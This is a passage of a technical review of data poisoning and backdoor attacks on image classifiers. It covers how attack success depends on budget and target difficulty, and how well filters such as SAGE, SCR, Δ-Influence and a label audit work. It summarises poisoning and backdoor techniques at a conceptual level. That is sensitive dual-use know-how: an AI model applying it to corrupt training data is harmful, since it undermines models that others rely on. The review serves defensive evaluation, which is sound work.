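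The benchmark is less informative about attacks with larger budgets. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested a limit of 250 poisons instead of 25, with the same 2,500 training images. Against a known network, feature collision then succeeded 93% of the time and Convex Polytope 49%, reversing their ranking with 25 poisons. However, 250 poisons amount to every image in one class.

### Why a percentage is a poor measure of the budget

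Papers on poisoning usually give the budget as a percentage of the training set. To test whether the percentage alone is enough to describe the budget, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept poisons at 1% of the training set and varied the set's size, using each attack's original conditions.

| Poisons and training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger backdoor |
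|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Which attack looks stronger depends on the number of images. In a test on 500 images, Convex Polytope appears to work every time and the clean-label backdoor appears nearly useless. With 50,000 images and the same percentage poisoned, the clean-label backdoor is much stronger.

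The reasons probably differ between attacks. A network needs to see a trigger on enough images to learn it. The clean-label backdoor succeeded at most 10% of the time with 200 or fewer poisons, 30% with 300 and 68% with 400. Convex Polytope has to overcome the clean images near the target, and a larger dataset contains more of them. Adding poisons in proportion to the dataset doesn't necessarily help, because the attack only requires the target to be somewhere inside the shape that the poisons form. When the researchers repeated the test under the benchmark's conditions, Convex Polytope's success rate rose from 19% with 5 poisons to 33% with 25, then fell to 4% with 500.

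It is also hard to tell from a percentage whether an attacker could place that many images. The researchers searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 images (frogs) and 14 (dogs). An attacker who controlled a tenth of one ImageNet class would have about 130 images, or 0.01% of the dataset. In Souri and colleagues' tests, gradient matching with 100 poisons succeeded on only 10–20% of ImageNet targets. But an attacker can control several sources, for instance by buying expired domains as Carlini and colleagues described, and so could place more images than the largest single source supplies.

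Poison budgets can also differ in whether the poisons replace clean images or are added to them. Most targeted attacks alter images already in the training set, which removes the clean versions. This makes the attack easier than adding the same number of poisons to an intact dataset. An attacker who posts images online for others to collect can usually only add images to the dataset.

### Clean-label poisons that look altered

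The limits on pixel changes in the original papers ranged from 8 levels to more than 25, and feature collision had no strict limit. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an image of a cat that feature collision made unrecognisable and one of a plane that Convex Polytope covered in noise. A person would probably still label the plane correctly but might not recognise the cat, in which case the attack is no longer clean-label.

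The 8-level test shows how much each attack depended on these visible changes. Convex Polytope's success rate fell only from 88% to 80%, so its poisons had more noise than they needed. Feature collision's rate fell from 92% to 7%. The limit rules out most of the 30% overlay that made feature collision work when the victim retrained every layer.

A pixel limit is only a rough substitute for asking people what they see. Scattered noise may be harder to notice than a smooth pattern on a plain background, even when both change pixels by eight levels. Schwarzschild and colleagues also point out that avoiding automatic filters may matter more to an attacker than looking natural, and their benchmark doesn't test this.

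### What an average over targets hides

Testing attacks under the same conditions makes them easier to compare, but each result is still an average over many targets. *Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*) examined the individual results of its 900 gradient-matching attacks, which paired each of 100 CIFAR-10 plane images with each of the nine other classes. Each attack had eight victim networks.

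The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight runs, while 17.44% succeeded in at most three (less than 40% of the time). Luck can't explain this spread, because if every attack had the same 79% chance in every run, about 15% would succeed all eight times and only about 1% would succeed three times or fewer.

Xu and colleagues' hypothesis is that a test image is easier to poison if networks find it harder to classify. To measure this, they use ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of correct predictions for one image over the whole of training:

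$$\mathrm{EPA}(x_t)=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(m,n)\text{ with } f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t}{M\times N}$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is the network after pass $n$ of training run $m$, $y_t$ is the correct class of the target $x_t$, and there are $M$ runs of $N$ passes each, all on clean data. Suppose we train three networks for four passes each and check how they classify the same photograph of a plane after every pass.

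| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Bird | Plane | Plane | Plane | 3 |
| Run 2 | Ship | Bird | Plane | Bird | 1 |
| Run 3 | Bird | Plane | Ship | Plane | 2 |

Six of the twelve predictions are correct, so the plane's EPA is 0.5, although two of the three finished networks classify it correctly. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes each. An image that every network learned on the fourth pass and never forgot would have an EPA of 37/40, or 0.925.

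They then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each CIFAR-10 class. For planes, the attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. The gap was smaller for cats and dogs, which were easy to poison even when their EPA was high.

Shafahi and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2018. They chose the 50 plane images that their network classified correctly but with the least confidence, and made 50 poisoned frog images for each. These attacks succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for randomly chosen planes. This is weak evidence by itself. If the 53% comes from 30 trials, as their other results for random targets do, a gap this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

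Their explanation is that an unusual image has few training images near it, so the decision boundary can move there without causing many other errors. The boundary also has to move less to misclassify an image that is already close to it.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) give a theoretical argument for the same pattern in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They propose that if the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an image correctly, a training set of $N$ images can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisons, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that with that many poisons, any random sample large enough to teach the right answer would probably contain at least one. With 50,000 training images, an image that takes 500 examples to learn could withstand roughly 100 poisons, and one that takes 5,000 could withstand about 10.

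The paper proves this relationship for several simplified tasks. In one, every input has an unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise. Changing about one training example is enough to make it misclassify an input that appears once in the training set, much like the lone examples in Feldman's theory. The conjecture concerns the strongest possible attack, which can remove clean images as well as add poisons, so it doesn't predict how well gradient matching will work.

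### Poisoning distance and the budget lower bound

EPA gives each image one score, but an image may be much easier to push towards one wrong class than another. Xu and colleagues therefore propose two measures that depend on the attacker's class $y_p$. Poisoning distance is the smallest single step that makes a clean network misclassify the target as that class:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\,w_c-\eta\,g)=y_p\},\qquad g=\nabla_w L(x_t,y_p;\,w_c)$$

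Here $w_c$ denotes the clean network's weights and $g$ is the target's gradient with the wrong label. Gradient matching is meant to reproduce this gradient, so the measure shows how far the weights would have to move if the match were perfect. The calculation needs only the finished network and the target image. It finds a step that is large enough, then repeatedly halves the range that contains the smallest such step.

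The weights after that step, $w_p$, also give an estimate of how many poisons an attacker would need. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, had studied which weights an attacker can reach by adding poisons. Training can settle at $w_p$ only if the gradients of the clean images and the poisons cancel there. This gives a minimum budget:

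$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{w_p\cdot g(D_c)}{W\bigl((c-1)/e\bigr)},\;0\right\}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the clean images $D_c$, on average, pull the weights back towards zero. The denominator is the strongest opposite pull that a poison can exert in a linear model with $c$ classes. Lambert's function $W(z)$ is the number $w$ for which $we^w=z$. With ten classes the denominator is about 1.10. So if the numerator is 0.0022, the poisons must make up at least 0.2% of the data, or about 100 images for CIFAR-10.

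Lu and colleagues proved their version of the bound for linear models with two classes, so their proof does not cover deep networks. The bound also applies to only one set of weights. Other weights that misclassify the target may be easier to reach, so an attack with a budget below $\tau$ can still succeed.

Both measures have modest predictive value. For each target class, Xu and colleagues compared the hardest poison class to reach with the easiest. For planes, success was 57% for the hardest class and 74% for the easiest, and the average distances were 0.119 and 0.105, respectively. Distance was shorter for the easier class in eight of the ten target classes, and the budget bound was lower in seven (all except dogs, horses and ships). Chance alone would give seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time. A comparison of 36,000 pairs of poison classes, each pair for the same image, gave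 better evidence for distance, because differences in distance generally followed differences in success.

### How well EPA predicts success

One objection to the gap between 47% and 94% is that some low-EPA images are misclassified without any attack. One car had an EPA of 0.03, so clean networks almost never recognised it. Across all ten classes, 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and poison class (13%) had at least one clean run, out of 100, that ended with the target classified as the poison class. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations when they tested distance and budget, but not when they compared high and low EPA.

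But these errors can't explain most of the gap. A clean network gives each image only one class, so even if it always misclassified a target, it would match only one of the nine poison classes. Errors without an attack could therefore produce an average success rate of at most 11%. Attacks on the car image with the EPA of 0.03 succeeded in 71 of 72 runs across all nine wrong classes.

Two further tests support this. One used transfer learning and only targets that all 100 clean networks classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 95% of the low-EPA targets and 50% of the high-EPA ones. Feature collision succeeded on 28% and 1%. The other test tried to get planes misclassified as birds and used only planes that the finished networks classified with high confidence. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on a group with an average EPA of 0.995 and 90% of the time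 on a group with an average of 0.925, although average confidence was above 99.8% in both. Confidence at the end of training can therefore be high even for targets whose vulnerability shows up earlier in training.

The evidence is much weaker for ordinary images. In a random sample of 200 planes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was −0.144, which is barely distinguishable from zero. A linear fit on EPA would explain about 2% of the variation in success. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, so the fit would explain about 26%.

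The main experiment compared the top 5% of a class with the bottom 5%, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for most images. But the correlation may also understate the relationship. Success was already 90% for planes with an EPA of about 0.92 and for one car with an EPA of 0.68, so most of the change may occur between 0.92 and 1, a pattern that a straight line fits badly. EPA therefore seems able to identify images that are unusually resistant to poisoning, but it is a poor guide to how two typical images differ.

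The pattern also failed to hold on TinyImageNet. In the first version of the study, the researchers tested four images at each extreme of EPA. For one poison class, gradient matching succeeded 19% of the time on the high-EPA images and 81% on the low-EPA ones, which they took as confirmation of the pattern. In the revised version, they report that EPA is much less predictive on this dataset, and suggest that the larger number of classes and the less distinct features make predictions unstable during clean training.

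*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) finds that in synthetic datasets with overlapping classes, nearly all groups of test points are vulnerable, and to a similar degree. When the classes are well separated, a group's vulnerability depends much more on its position. This pattern may also fit the small gaps for cats and dogs and the failure on TinyImageNet, but the attackers in that study could change labels as well as features.

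Xu and colleagues suggest that defenders could use EPA to find important images that need extra protection. EPA requires the correct label, which a defender often won't have. As a substitute, Xu and colleagues use the share of predictions that go to an image's most common predicted class. Among the fifth of CIFAR-10 test images with the most consistent predictions, that class was correct 99.6% of the time. In the least consistent fifth, it was correct only 46% of the time, so the substitute is least reliable for the images that are likely to be most vulnerable.

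### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation should first report how often a model trained on clean data already predicts the attacker's class for the target. In the CIFAR-10 transfer learning benchmark, the unknown networks misclassify about 20–25% of test images even without poisons. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, an attack with no effect would appear to succeed 2–3% of the time. Feature collision's 7% success rate is therefore only a few points above this baseline. The baseline can be much higher for a particular target. Dao and colleagues' model misclassified one volunteer in sunglasses as another 26.2% of the time before they added any photographs, so the added photographs do not account for all of the 75.2% they measured afterwards.

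The number of trials determines how precise a success rate is. For a rate $p$ measured over $N$ independent trials, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points for ten trials, 9 for 30 and 5 for 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the original papers used 30 trials for feature collision, 50 for Convex Polytope and ten for the hidden trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10. Repeated failure doesn't prove that an attack never works, since an attack with a true success rate of 10% would have about a 7% chance of failing 25 trials in a row.

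Training many victims on the same few targets is not a substitute for testing more targets. In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, success on planes for the hardest poison class averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 42 points between targets. With ten such targets and eight victims each, the standard error would be about 13 points, but treating the 80 runs as independent would give less than 6. The spread is probably smaller for random planes, because these planes were the extremes. Retraining is still useful because it shows whether an individual result is reproducible.

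The poisoning budget should include the number of poisons and the sizes of the dataset and the poisoned class. *Checkerboard* (2026), which describes a clean-label backdoor, is a good recent example. With 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.04% of the time on average over all ten target classes, and the poisoned models had a clean accuracy of 94.43%. On IN-100, the attack used 520 poisons and succeeded 82.92% of the time over ten target classes. The paper also gives the result for each class, so readers can check whether a few easy classes account for the high average.

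To show that poisons are hard to see, researchers should state the limit on pixel changes, print examples not chosen for their appearance, and ask people to label the finished images. Souri and colleagues had annotators label the generated base images but not the final poisons.

Tests on victim models the attacker doesn't know should vary the architecture, starting weights and training procedure. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge to measure the strongest threat, so their 79% is a poor estimate of what an attacker without that knowledge could achieve.

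An evaluation should report results for the targets that are hardest to poison, with a budget small enough to reveal differences. When Xu and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 to attack dogs, success was 96% on high-EPA images and 99% on low-EPA ones. At 0.1%, success fell to 26% and 66%. A larger budget doesn't always overcome a target's resistance. In another test, on ten images from each extreme, increasing the budget from 500 poisons to 2,500 raised success on the high-EPA images only from 64% to 73%. On the low-EPA images, 50 poisons were enough for 70% success. A defence that looks effective on average therefore also needs testing against the easiest targets.

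## Finding poisons without discarding hard but correct images

Most filters that remove poisons before training look for unusual images, but hard images with correct labels are also unusual, and a network may need them. *SAGE*, by Han and colleagues, describes a filter that uses a few images an expert has already checked. In the main tests, the filter removed nearly all the poisons and about 1% or less of the clean images, but the paper does not report whether those clean images were the hard ones.

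### Why a small error rate removes many clean images

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, of which 50 are poisons. A filter catches 90% of the poisons and wrongly flags 2% of the clean images.

| | In the dataset | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Clean images | 49,950 | 999 | 48,951 |

Only about 4% of the removed images are poisons, because clean images outnumber poisons by 999 to 1. The filter would have to flag no more than 0.09% of the clean images for at least half of the removed images to be poisons. The five remaining poisons would probably be too few to attack a network trained from scratch, though one can be enough when the attacker knows the victim's features.

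Losing 999 random images would hardly affect accuracy. But when Feldman and Zhang removed at most 1,015 influential training images from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. How much a filter lowers accuracy therefore depends on which clean images it removes as well as how many.

### What filters assume about poisons

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that backdoor defences have to rely on assumptions. Many filters assume that poisons lie apart from clean images in feature space. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisons doesn't help a network classify clean images. An attacker who knows the assumption can often violate it. For instance, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that simple outlier filters miss clean-label poisons because these poisons tend to lie close to ordinary images.

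Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter on 2,000 poisons made by gradient matching, which made up 40% of one CIFAR-10 class. Of the 500 images the filter removed, 248 were poisons and 252 were clean. Removing 500 images from that class at random would have caught 200 poisons on average, so the filter was only slightly better than chance.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature $\phi$ as

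$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

where $g_\phi(k)$ is a model's average performance on images with the feature after training on $k$ other images that have it. A trigger is strong because each extra poisoned image helps the model learn it quickly. However, a rare breed of dog is also strong by this definition, as they point out, because one more photograph of the breed greatly improves accuracy on it. If the attacker's trigger were weaker than that, the filter could remove the dogs instead.

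Some backdoor filters look for images with a low loss, which poisoned images tend to have because a network usually learns a trigger quickly. These filters should spare most hard images, but *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean images end training with a loss just as low.

### Comparing each image with 22 verified ones

SAGE first trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to turn each image into a feature vector of 256 numbers. At each training step, the network predicts the classes of some images from their similarity to others with known labels, so it learns to give images of the same class similar feature vectors. The defender then freezes the network's weights and never trains it on the dataset under attack.

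For CIFAR-10, an expert verifies 22 images from the poisoned training set. Twenty are clean, two from each class, and two are poisons. SAGE scores every other image $x_i$ by its similarity to these:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(x_i,x_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(x_i,x_j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 if verified image $x_j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features. The number $\tau$, which the network learns in training, controls how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

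For example, suppose $\tau$ is 13, close to the value learned in one set of tests. The verified poisons are frogs, and every similarity not shown in the table is 0.5.

| Image to score | Similarity to the two poisons | Similarity to the two clean images of its class | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned frog | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.58 | Removed |
| Clean frog | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.46 | Kept |
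| Clean truck | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.02 | Kept |

The truck is safe, but a small change in similarity would be enough to remove the clean frog. In this example, the clean images most at risk are in the class the attacker poisoned.

### Poisons removed, images lost and accuracy

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three targeted attacks, each with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels, and the table shows averages over 20 trials. The victim trained only a new last layer in the first two rows and the whole network from scratch in the third.

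| Attack | Success before and after | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25%, 0% | 497 | 272 | 94.6%, 93.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100%, 0% | 496 | 336 | 94.6%, 93.8% |
| Gradient matching | 95%, 5% | 480 | 417 | 94.9%, 89.9% |

SAGE removed 96% to 100% of the poisons and 0.6% to 1.0% of the clean images, including at limits of 8 and 22 levels. EPIC, an earlier filter that discards images with isolated gradients, also cut the success rate of gradient matching to 5%, but it removed about 20,000 images.

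The removal of images can't explain most of the five-point fall in accuracy for gradient matching. Deep k-NN, which removes images whose label disagrees with those of their nearest neighbours in feature space, removed only 225 images in the same test, yet accuracy fell to 90.1%. Han and colleagues do not explain this. The networks trained after filtering may have used different settings from the undefended ones. Different settings might also account for some of the protection, since Deep k-NN found only 39 of the 500 poisons but the attack's success rate dropped to 10%.

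On TinyImageNet, SAGE removed only 126 of 250 poisons, along with 61 clean images. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 30% (6 of 20 trials) to 10% (2 of 20), and accuracy stayed at about 62%. This is weak evidence of protection, because a drop that size would happen by chance about 24% of the time.

SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors. It cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but the three attacks from *Wicked Oddities*, which started at 90% to 94%, still succeeded 27% to 46% of the time. Those attacks put the trigger on hard images, which may make the poisons harder to separate from clean images, but the triggers also differ, so it's unclear which difference is responsible. SAGE lowered accuracy by 2.4 points against Narcissus and by at most 0.5 points against the others. Another filter, FLARE, reduced the success rate of the *Wicked Oddities* attacks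 to at most 10%, but accuracy fell to around 50%.

SAGE also requires somebody to find two poisons first. If 1% of the images are poisons, an expert who recognised every one would need to inspect about 200 random images to find two. With 50 poisons in 50,000 images, the expert would need to inspect about 2,000. Han and colleagues did not test so few poisons, or an attacker who deliberately makes the poisons unlike one another.

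### Whether filters remove more rare images

The SAGE results don't directly show whether rare or hard images were more likely to be removed. The closest evidence comes from a test of how to choose the verified clean images. SAGE removed roughly 180 to 220 clean images when the verified set represented every class equally, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when the set was chosen at random. A random set of 20 images leaves out about one of the ten classes on average, and clean images from a missing class have no similar verified images to help identify them as clean.

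The same thing could happen within a class. Two ordinary dog photos cannot represent every kind of dog photo, so a photo of a dog swimming may be more similar to a verified poison than to either of them. SAGE therefore probably removes rare images more often than common ones, but nobody has tested this. More verified images would help, though even two per class would mean verifying 2,000 images for ImageNet.

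Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, try to account for ordinary variation directly. Their detector approximates each image's features with an average of those of verified clean images from the same class, weighted separately for each image. For example, it might approximate a photo of a swimming dog by combining the features of photos of dogs on grass and dogs near water. The detector then looks for leftover differences that many images in a class share, because poisons with the same trigger should all differ in the same direction, while unusual clean photos should each differ in their own way.

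Across 12 backdoor attacks, the detector caught more than 99.5% of the poisons on average and flagged fewer than 2% of clean images. After retraining, accuracy was within 0.3 points of the result from removing only the poisons, so wrongly removing clean images had little effect on overall accuracy. However, the detector needs 30 verified images per class, and the tests did not include attacks on a single target image.

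Filters can also remove data when there are no poisons. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, tested a filter for captioned images that adjusts how much it removes for each dataset. It removed 5% to 10% of the examples in clean datasets from one source, and 20% in a clean mixture of sources. Rare classes may lose the largest share of their images. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes a detector that tracks each image's loss during training, and warns that the detector may flag minority classes more often because their losses are less stable. If the affected classes were small, these errors would barely change the filter's average accuracy.

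### Older defences against Guided Diffusion Poisoning

Souri and colleagues tried three older defences on their generated poisons:

- Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the images' features vary most, then removes images that lie unusually far along it.
- Differentially private training limits the effect of each image by adding random noise to the gradients.
- The data augmentation they used, called mixup, trains the network on blends of two images and their labels.

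The table shows results for 50 poisons in CIFAR-10. The accuracy figures are from the attacks on a single target image.

| Defence | Success on one target image | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 92.2% | 48% |
| Spectral signatures | 50% | 90.2% | 16% |
| Private training | 50% | 91.3% | 28% |
| Data augmentation | 40% | 91.4% | 24% |

If the target-image results come from ten targets, as in their main experiments, even the fall from 70% to 40% could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose settings that kept accuracy high. Stronger settings can reduce the attack's success much further, but they also lower accuracy substantially.

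Private training and mixup don't remove any images, but they can make rare ones less useful. Private training limits the influence of every image, so it should make learning from a lone example harder.

### Tracing one error back to its training images

A defender who missed the poisons may later notice a wrong prediction. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one affected test image and looks for the training images responsible.

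Their method builds on Koh and Liang's influence estimates. It gives the test image a random label, applies an ordinary change such as blurring or rotation, and calculates how much the influence of each training image changes:

$$\Delta(i,j)=\text{infl}\bigl(z_i,\,g_j(t)\bigr)-\text{infl}(z_i,\,t)$$

where $z_i$ is a training image, $t$ is the test image with the model's wrong label, and $g_j$ is the $j$-th transformation. Suppose that poisoned frogs have made a network label a particular plane "frog". Their influence supports that label for that picture, so it should collapse when the plane is blurred and labelled "ship". The influence of a clean image may rise or fall. The method repeats this with several transformations and flags the training images whose influence drops sharply in nearly all of them. The defender then retrains without those images.

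Ordinary influence estimates are poor at finding poisons because they rank training images by a single score, and clean images that resemble the test image can also score highly. The approximations behind the scores are also unreliable for deep networks. The next table compares Δ-Influence with EK-FAC, the estimate it builds on. Each CIFAR-10 training set contained 500 poisons, and the counts of clean images are roughly calculated from the reported percentages.

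| Attack | Poisons found, Δ-Influence | Clean images flagged, Δ-Influence | Poisons found, EK-FAC | Clean images flagged, EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 97 | 2,800 | 87 | 11,000 |
| Small patch, wrong labels | 496 | 2,300 | 336 | 12,000 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image, wrong labels | 500 | 3,300 | 500 | 17,000 |

Across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Δ-Influence reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset. EK-FAC and the best other method each did so in three. Changing the test image's label was mainly responsible for finding poisons, while changing the image itself reduced the number of clean images flagged.

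Δ-Influence still flags 5% to 7% of the clean images in CIFAR-10, a larger share than SAGE removes. More evidence helps. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the share of flagged images that were poisons rose from 49% to 67% when the defender had five affected test images instead of one. (This was for the small patch. An attack on a single target produces only one affected image.)

Δ-Influence found only 19% of the gradient-matching poisons, yet removing the images it flagged reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. Removing the other 81% of the poisons instead left it at 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisons cause nearly all of the attack's effect. This may be right, but the first test also removed about 2,800 clean images, while the second removed none. Some of those clean images may have been natural poisons for the target. Removing only the 97 poisons it found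 would show whether removing the clean images was also necessary to stop the attack.

The method needs only a wrong prediction, so it could in principle also trace ordinary errors to unaltered images, but the researchers did not try this.

### Checking labels when the images are unaltered

Dey and Islam (2026) studied a clean-image backdoor that relabels 1,500 CIFAR-10 training images (3%) in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. None of the training images contains the trigger, so the defender again has to tell mislabeled images from hard but correctly labeled ones.

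Many defences look for wrong labels in the features of a network trained on those labels. Dey and Islam show that this works badly because the network changes its features to fit the wrong labels, which makes those labels look right. They tested an attack that makes a network label dogs as cats when a trigger is present, and scored each image by how many of its neighbours in feature space had a different label. In the poisoned network's features, a relabelled image scored higher than a correctly labelled one only 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. In the features of DINOv2, a public network trained without labels, it scored higher 97% of the time.

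Their best audit compares each image with the average features of every class:

$$p(i)=\max_c\; f_i\cdot\mu_c\;-\;f_i\cdot\mu_{y_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the image's list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $y_i$ is the image's given label. The score is zero if the given class fits best and positive if another class fits better. A second pass recalculates the averages without the fifth of each class that lies furthest from its centre. SPECTRE, the older defence in the table, searches the poisoned network's features for unusual directions.

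| Attack | Defence | Images removed | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer | Label audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Label audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Only 1,500 labels were wrong, so at least 1,481 of the images the audit removed in the truck attack were clean. Accuracy was still within half a point of that of a network trained on entirely correct labels.

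The audit deletes far more clean images when classes look alike. To catch 90% of the wrong labels, it has to delete 69 clean images in the truck attack and 2,082 in the dog attack. Filtering out the images with the highest loss would delete about 14,000 and 29,000 clean images, respectively.

Dey and Islam also counted the dog images that an attacker could relabel "cat" without the new label conflicting with the labels of similar images. For 265 dog images, at least half of the 20 nearest neighbours were cats. No truck image had that many deer among its nearest neighbours. An audit that compares an image's label with its neighbours' labels would therefore tend to delete these dog images when they are labelled correctly and keep them when somebody has relabelled them "cat".

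A high detection score also doesn't guarantee a safer model. In the dog attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, ranked wrong labels slightly better overall than the audit did, but after it removed the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time. The score covers the whole ranking, including tens of thousands of images that nobody would delete, so it is a poor measure of how accurate the ranking is for the few thousand at the top.

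These tests cover one dataset and one victim architecture. DINOv2 already recognises CIFAR-10's classes very well, so the audit may be much less useful for medical or satellite images. When an attacker who knew about the audit chose labels to evade it, it found only 1.4% of them. It is also unlikely to detect most clean-label poisons, because their labels match what the pictures show.

### Defences with a guarantee

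A certified defence guarantees that no attack within a fixed poison budget can change a particular prediction. One common method divides the training set into separate groups, trains a model on each, and takes a vote. If the groups are fixed in advance, altering one image can change only one vote.

For example, suppose 50 models each train on 1,000 images, and 38 of them classify a photograph as a bird while 12 classify it as a dog. Altering any 12 training images could at most narrow the vote to 26 to 24, so the prediction would still be "bird", but altering 13 could produce a tie.

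The guarantee requires most of the models to learn the right answer, each from a small group of images. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many useful features appear in only a few training images, so these defences can certify robustness against only a limited number of poisons while remaining accurate. A rare photograph, like a poison, is in only one group and can change only one vote. Voting therefore protects a prediction from a single poison but also stops a single rare image from correcting it, unless the other models are almost evenly split.
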